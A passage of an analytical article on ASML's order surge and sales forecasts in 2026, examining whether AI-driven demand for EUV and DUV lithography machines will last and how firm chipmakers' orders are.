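The October release was more encouraging. Fouquet said that investment in AI was now reaching more customers, in advanced logic as well as DRAM, and EUV bookings for the quarter slightly exceeded those of the previous two quarters combined. He no longer expected sales in 2026 to fall below those of 2025, though he did not forecast growth. Because he also expected sales to China to drop significantly, even flat sales would have required customers elsewhere to buy more.

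ASML did not name the additional customers, so the release does not show whether Intel or Samsung had begun to recover or whether rivals already doing well had simply ordered more. It also did not settle the question about consumer products, since chipmakers could be adding all this capacity for data centres. The July caution about 2026 turned out to be unnecessary. By January, Fouquet said that customers had begun to invest in new capacity, and sales grew strongly in 2026.

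## Record orders in 2026 and the question of how long AI demand will last

On 28 January 2026, ASML reported a surge in orders after most of 2025 had passed without one. Bookings in the fourth quarter were a record €13.2 billion, more than twice the €6.32 billion analysts had expected, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The backlog at the end of 2025 was €38.8 billion, compared with sales of €32.7 billion for the year, according to StatementDog's transcript of the investor call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

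Fouquet told that day's press conference that it had been "frustrating" to hear about so much investment in AI while chipmakers were not yet adding capacity. That had changed in the last three months, he said in remarks transcribed in AllMind's *Q4 2025 ASML Holding NV Earnings Call*. Makers of both logic and memory chips had started to believe that AI demand would last. He expected them to want machines as quickly as possible, because in 2026 "capacity will mean market share".

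Chipmakers were running out of capacity that was idle or could be converted, which was probably a cause of the orders alongside their belief that AI demand would last. By January, memory makers expected supply to stay very tight through at least 2026, and memory accounted for 56% of the quarter's bookings. A chipmaker that has run out of capacity must add some to sell more, even if it has doubts about the next decade.

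### More wafers for each AI system

Fouquet's argument at the 2024 investor day did not settle how many chips AI companies would buy. In January he added that the most advanced AI products, such as Nvidia's, had recently needed 16 times as many transistors every two years, compared with the doubling in Moore's law. If smaller transistors provide a doubling, the remaining factor of eight has to come from more silicon, and therefore more wafers.

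His example was Nvidia's Blackwell system, which takes about two and a half wafers to make. The product Nvidia plans for 2027 would take ten. He expected advanced logic and advanced memory to grow by more than 20% a year "for the foreseeable future", compared with a historical 6% or 7% for logic and memory overall. In 2024, Harchandani had forecast growth of 18% a year for server chips.

The example is less extreme than the general claim of a sixteenfold increase every two years, since four times as many wafers at double the density gives eight times as many transistors. Neither rate can last long. Sixteenfold growth every two years would compound to about a millionfold increase in a decade.

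The example also counts wafers per system, while ASML's sales depend on the total number of wafers. A system with four times the silicon does much more work than the old one, and if customers bought only a quarter as many systems, Nvidia would need no extra wafers. Fouquet's argument therefore holds only if the use of AI grows faster than the power of each system, much as his reply to the DeepSeek scare held only if use grew faster than costs fell. The orders of 2026 suggest that chipmakers expect such growth for the next few years.

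### A forecast raised three times

In January, ASML expected sales of €34 billion to €39 billion in 2026. Dassen said the range was wide partly because sales depended on how quickly customers finished their factories. ASML raised its forecast in April, July and October.

In April, ASML reported first-quarter sales of €8.8 billion and a gross margin of 53%. That month Fouquet promised shareholders that ASML would avoid becoming the chip industry's bottleneck "by all possible means", according to a Reuters article published by KSL, *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*.

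By July the forecast was €43 billion to €45 billion. In its results release, ASML (2026) also said it expected to ship about 65 ordinary EUV machines in 2026 and planned to add 30% to that capacity for 2027, which would give about 85. It was studying another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. It had similar plans for immersion machines, starting from about 130.

The machines due in 2027 are also faster. Dassen estimated that the total wafer capacity of the EUV machines ASML ships would therefore rise by about 45% that year, according to StatementDog's call transcript, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Fouquet said both increases would fit in ASML's existing buildings, which limits what the company would lose if demand fell short.

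In October, ASML reported record quarterly sales of €11.7 billion and narrowed its full-year sales forecast to €44–45 billion. The midpoint is 36% above 2025 sales, according to *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界. Fouquet said that customers kept raising their forecasts of the machines they would need, and that most expected the shortage to last until at least 2028.

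He also acknowledged that ASML's supply would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. Three months earlier, he had told analysts that ASML had the capacity to meet demand, but warned that demand was "still fluctuating". KSL reported that ASML was now considering adding perhaps a dozen EUV machines to the 110 for 2028.

TSMC, ASML's top customer, was less worried. It said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to hold back its expansion, and in October it kept its 2026 investment budget at $60 billion to $64 billion. TSMC could be right even if equipment is short, provided it ordered early enough and the shortage falls mainly on other chipmakers.

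### The low case, four years early

ASML expects its 2026 revenue to reach €44 billion, its low scenario for 2030. As recently as January, it had left its 2030 range unchanged. The midpoint of its forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026, €14.7 billion, equals almost €59 billion a year. That somewhat overstates the current pace, because the quarter is unusually strong compared with the rest of the year.

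Total sales are closer to the scenario than the mix of sales is. The table takes ASML's 2025 sales, in billions of euros, and applies the growth rates the company gave in July. "Other machines" means DUV, measurement and inspection machines.

| | 2025 | Growth expected in July | Implied for 2026 | Low case, 2030 | High case, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 11.6 | 45% | 16.8 | 22 | 32 |
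| Other machines | 12.8 | 25% | 16.0 | 11 | 15 |
| Installed base management | 8.2 | 30% | 10.7 | 11 | 13 |
| Total | 32.7 | | 43.5 | 44 | 60 |

Service and upgrades almost exactly match the low case. EUV sales are about €5 billion below it, while sales of other machines are €5 billion above it and exceed even the high case. These two differences cancel out, so ASML has reached the low case's total early.

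Sales have shifted towards EUV, as the model predicted, but much less so far. EUV rises from 48% of machine sales in 2025 to 51% in 2026, compared with about two-thirds in all three of the model's scenarios. In the low scenario, sales of other machines also fall below their 2025 level, but they are growing quickly.

ASML's executives did not foresee this even in the short term. In January they expected sales of these machines to be about the same in 2026 as in 2025. Dassen said in July that ASML had told Zeiss, which makes its optics, to prepare for far fewer immersion machines than customers turned out to want.

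Some of the extra DUV demand comes from AI, since AI chips need DUV layers too. Fouquet argued in January that AI would help the whole product range, because AI relies on data from sensors made with older technology. But China accounts for about 20% of ASML's 2026 sales, and Dassen said the extra demand there came mainly from logic chips for the domestic market. Reaching €44 billion early is therefore weaker evidence that AI is the main driver of demand than it seems from the total alone.

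EUV sales could still catch up. If revenue per machine stayed at its 2026 level, 110 machines would bring in about €28 billion in 2028, which is between the moderate and high cases for 2030. Faster models and the price increases ASML plans for 2027 and 2028 would raise that figure. But when Dassen discussed the 110 machines in July, he said ASML did not yet have orders for that many.

ASML expected its machine sales for memory to rise by 75% in 2026, from €8.4 billion to about €14.7 billion. This increase would account for about three-quarters of the growth in all its machine sales. Both more wafers and more layers per wafer contributed, as assumed in the model.

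ASML will replace or update the 2024 scenarios at its next investor day on 10 June 2027. It could reach the low case early and still fall below it in 2030, because equipment sales can drop after a boom.

### How firm the orders are

Fouquet's evidence that demand will last comes mostly from his customers. In July he said chipmakers' long-term agreements with their own buyers gave them "quite unprecedented visibility" of the market. The chipmakers in turn were giving ASML forecasts several years ahead. ASML had almost all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and a large number for 2028. Dassen said it had been many years since ASML had so many orders two years ahead.

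Outsiders now have less information to check this against. ASML published no bookings figure with its July results, and Dassen declined to say how much of the planned 2028 capacity customers had ordered.

Orders placed during a shortage can also exaggerate what customers need. Chipmakers can reserve more EUV machines than they need, or reserve them earlier, and Fouquet's remark that capacity would mean market share describes their motive fairly well. They cannot place the same order with several suppliers and later cancel all but one, as buyers in many industries do when they fear a shortage, because only ASML sells EUV machines.

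ASML has taken some precautions. It now asks for sizeable down payments, which Dassen called "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. A hypothetical example shows how far they help. Suppose a chipmaker has paid 20% of the price of a $200 million machine:

- If it cancels, it loses the $40 million it has paid but avoids paying another $160 million.
- It will therefore cancel if it expects the machine to be worth less than $160 million to it.

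A payment of that size would discourage a chipmaker from reserving a machine just in case. It would do less to prevent cancellations in a severe slump, when a new machine might stand idle for years.

ASML is also not yet accepting orders for 2029 and 2030. Dassen said it did not want to fill those years with orders from some customers and then have to turn away another. Han Dieperink, the investment chief at Aureus, a wealth manager that owns ASML shares, saw the talks about those years as evidence that demand could exceed supply well beyond the current cycle. But the talks are weak evidence, because customers might start them out of fear of missing out rather than an expected need for the machines, and they risk little by asking at this stage.

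The shortage may make the boom last longer. If ASML can deliver only 85 ordinary EUV machines in 2027, chipmakers cannot overbuild as quickly as they otherwise might, and some of their demand moves into later years. The shortage also gives ASML a cushion, since some customers could drop out before ASML had unsold machines. The size of this cushion depends on how many of the orders reflect real need.

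### A small group of buyers at the end of the chain

The agreements, forecasts and orders largely depend on the same cloud companies and AI developers, so they are not fully separate pieces of evidence. A long-term agreement is only as reliable as the buyer's ability to pay. Demand from both logic and memory makers is only partly reassuring, because AI servers contain both kinds of chip and a cut in server spending would reduce demand for both.

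Some of the large cloud companies now spend more cash than their businesses bring in. They can cover the difference for a time from savings or by borrowing, but this makes their plans more sensitive to interest rates and lenders' confidence. On 15 October, the day after ASML's results, the cost of insuring against defaults by American technology companies reached a record, and ASML's shares fell 5% as the wider market dropped. Janardan Menon, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, named financing and shortages of electricity for data centres as risks to ASML.

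ASML's orders could fall without a collapse in AI spending. In January, Fouquet said EUV capacity had grown by an average of 25% a year in recent years. At that rate, chipmakers with the equivalent of 100 machines add 25 in a year. If growth slows to 10% the next year, they add only 12 or 13 to their 125, so orders halve even though chipmakers are still expanding capacity. More exposures per wafer would soften the drop in sales of new machines, but it would still be sharp. Revenue from servicing existing machines would continue.

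Memory chips add to this risk because their makers have often expanded together when prices were high and cut back when the new supply pushed prices down. They now plan several very large factories, which will open in phases over the coming years. Long-term agreements may make this cycle milder than earlier ones, especially if they fix prices as well as volumes. If they fix only volumes, a fall in prices could still leave memory makers with less money for new machines.

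ASML's sales will probably be strong in 2027, because it has nearly all the EUV orders it needs and customers want more than it can make. Strong sales in 2028 are less certain, but ASML already has many early orders for that year. For 2029 and 2030 there are only forecasts and expressions of interest, and these depend on AI companies earning enough from their data centres to keep building more.

Investors seem to make a similar distinction. ASML's share price fell from more than 45 times expected earnings in June to about 30 times in October, even though analysts were raising their earnings estimates. Menon attributed the fall mainly to doubts about very high expectations for 2028 and 2029, and thought the ratio could drop to the low 20s in a downturn. Mark Sloan of Stonehage Fleming, whose fund owns ASML shares, thought the lower price made them attractive and expected supply to remain the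 main constraint. The first phase of ASML's expansion in Eindhoven, which would ease that constraint, is not due to open until 2029.
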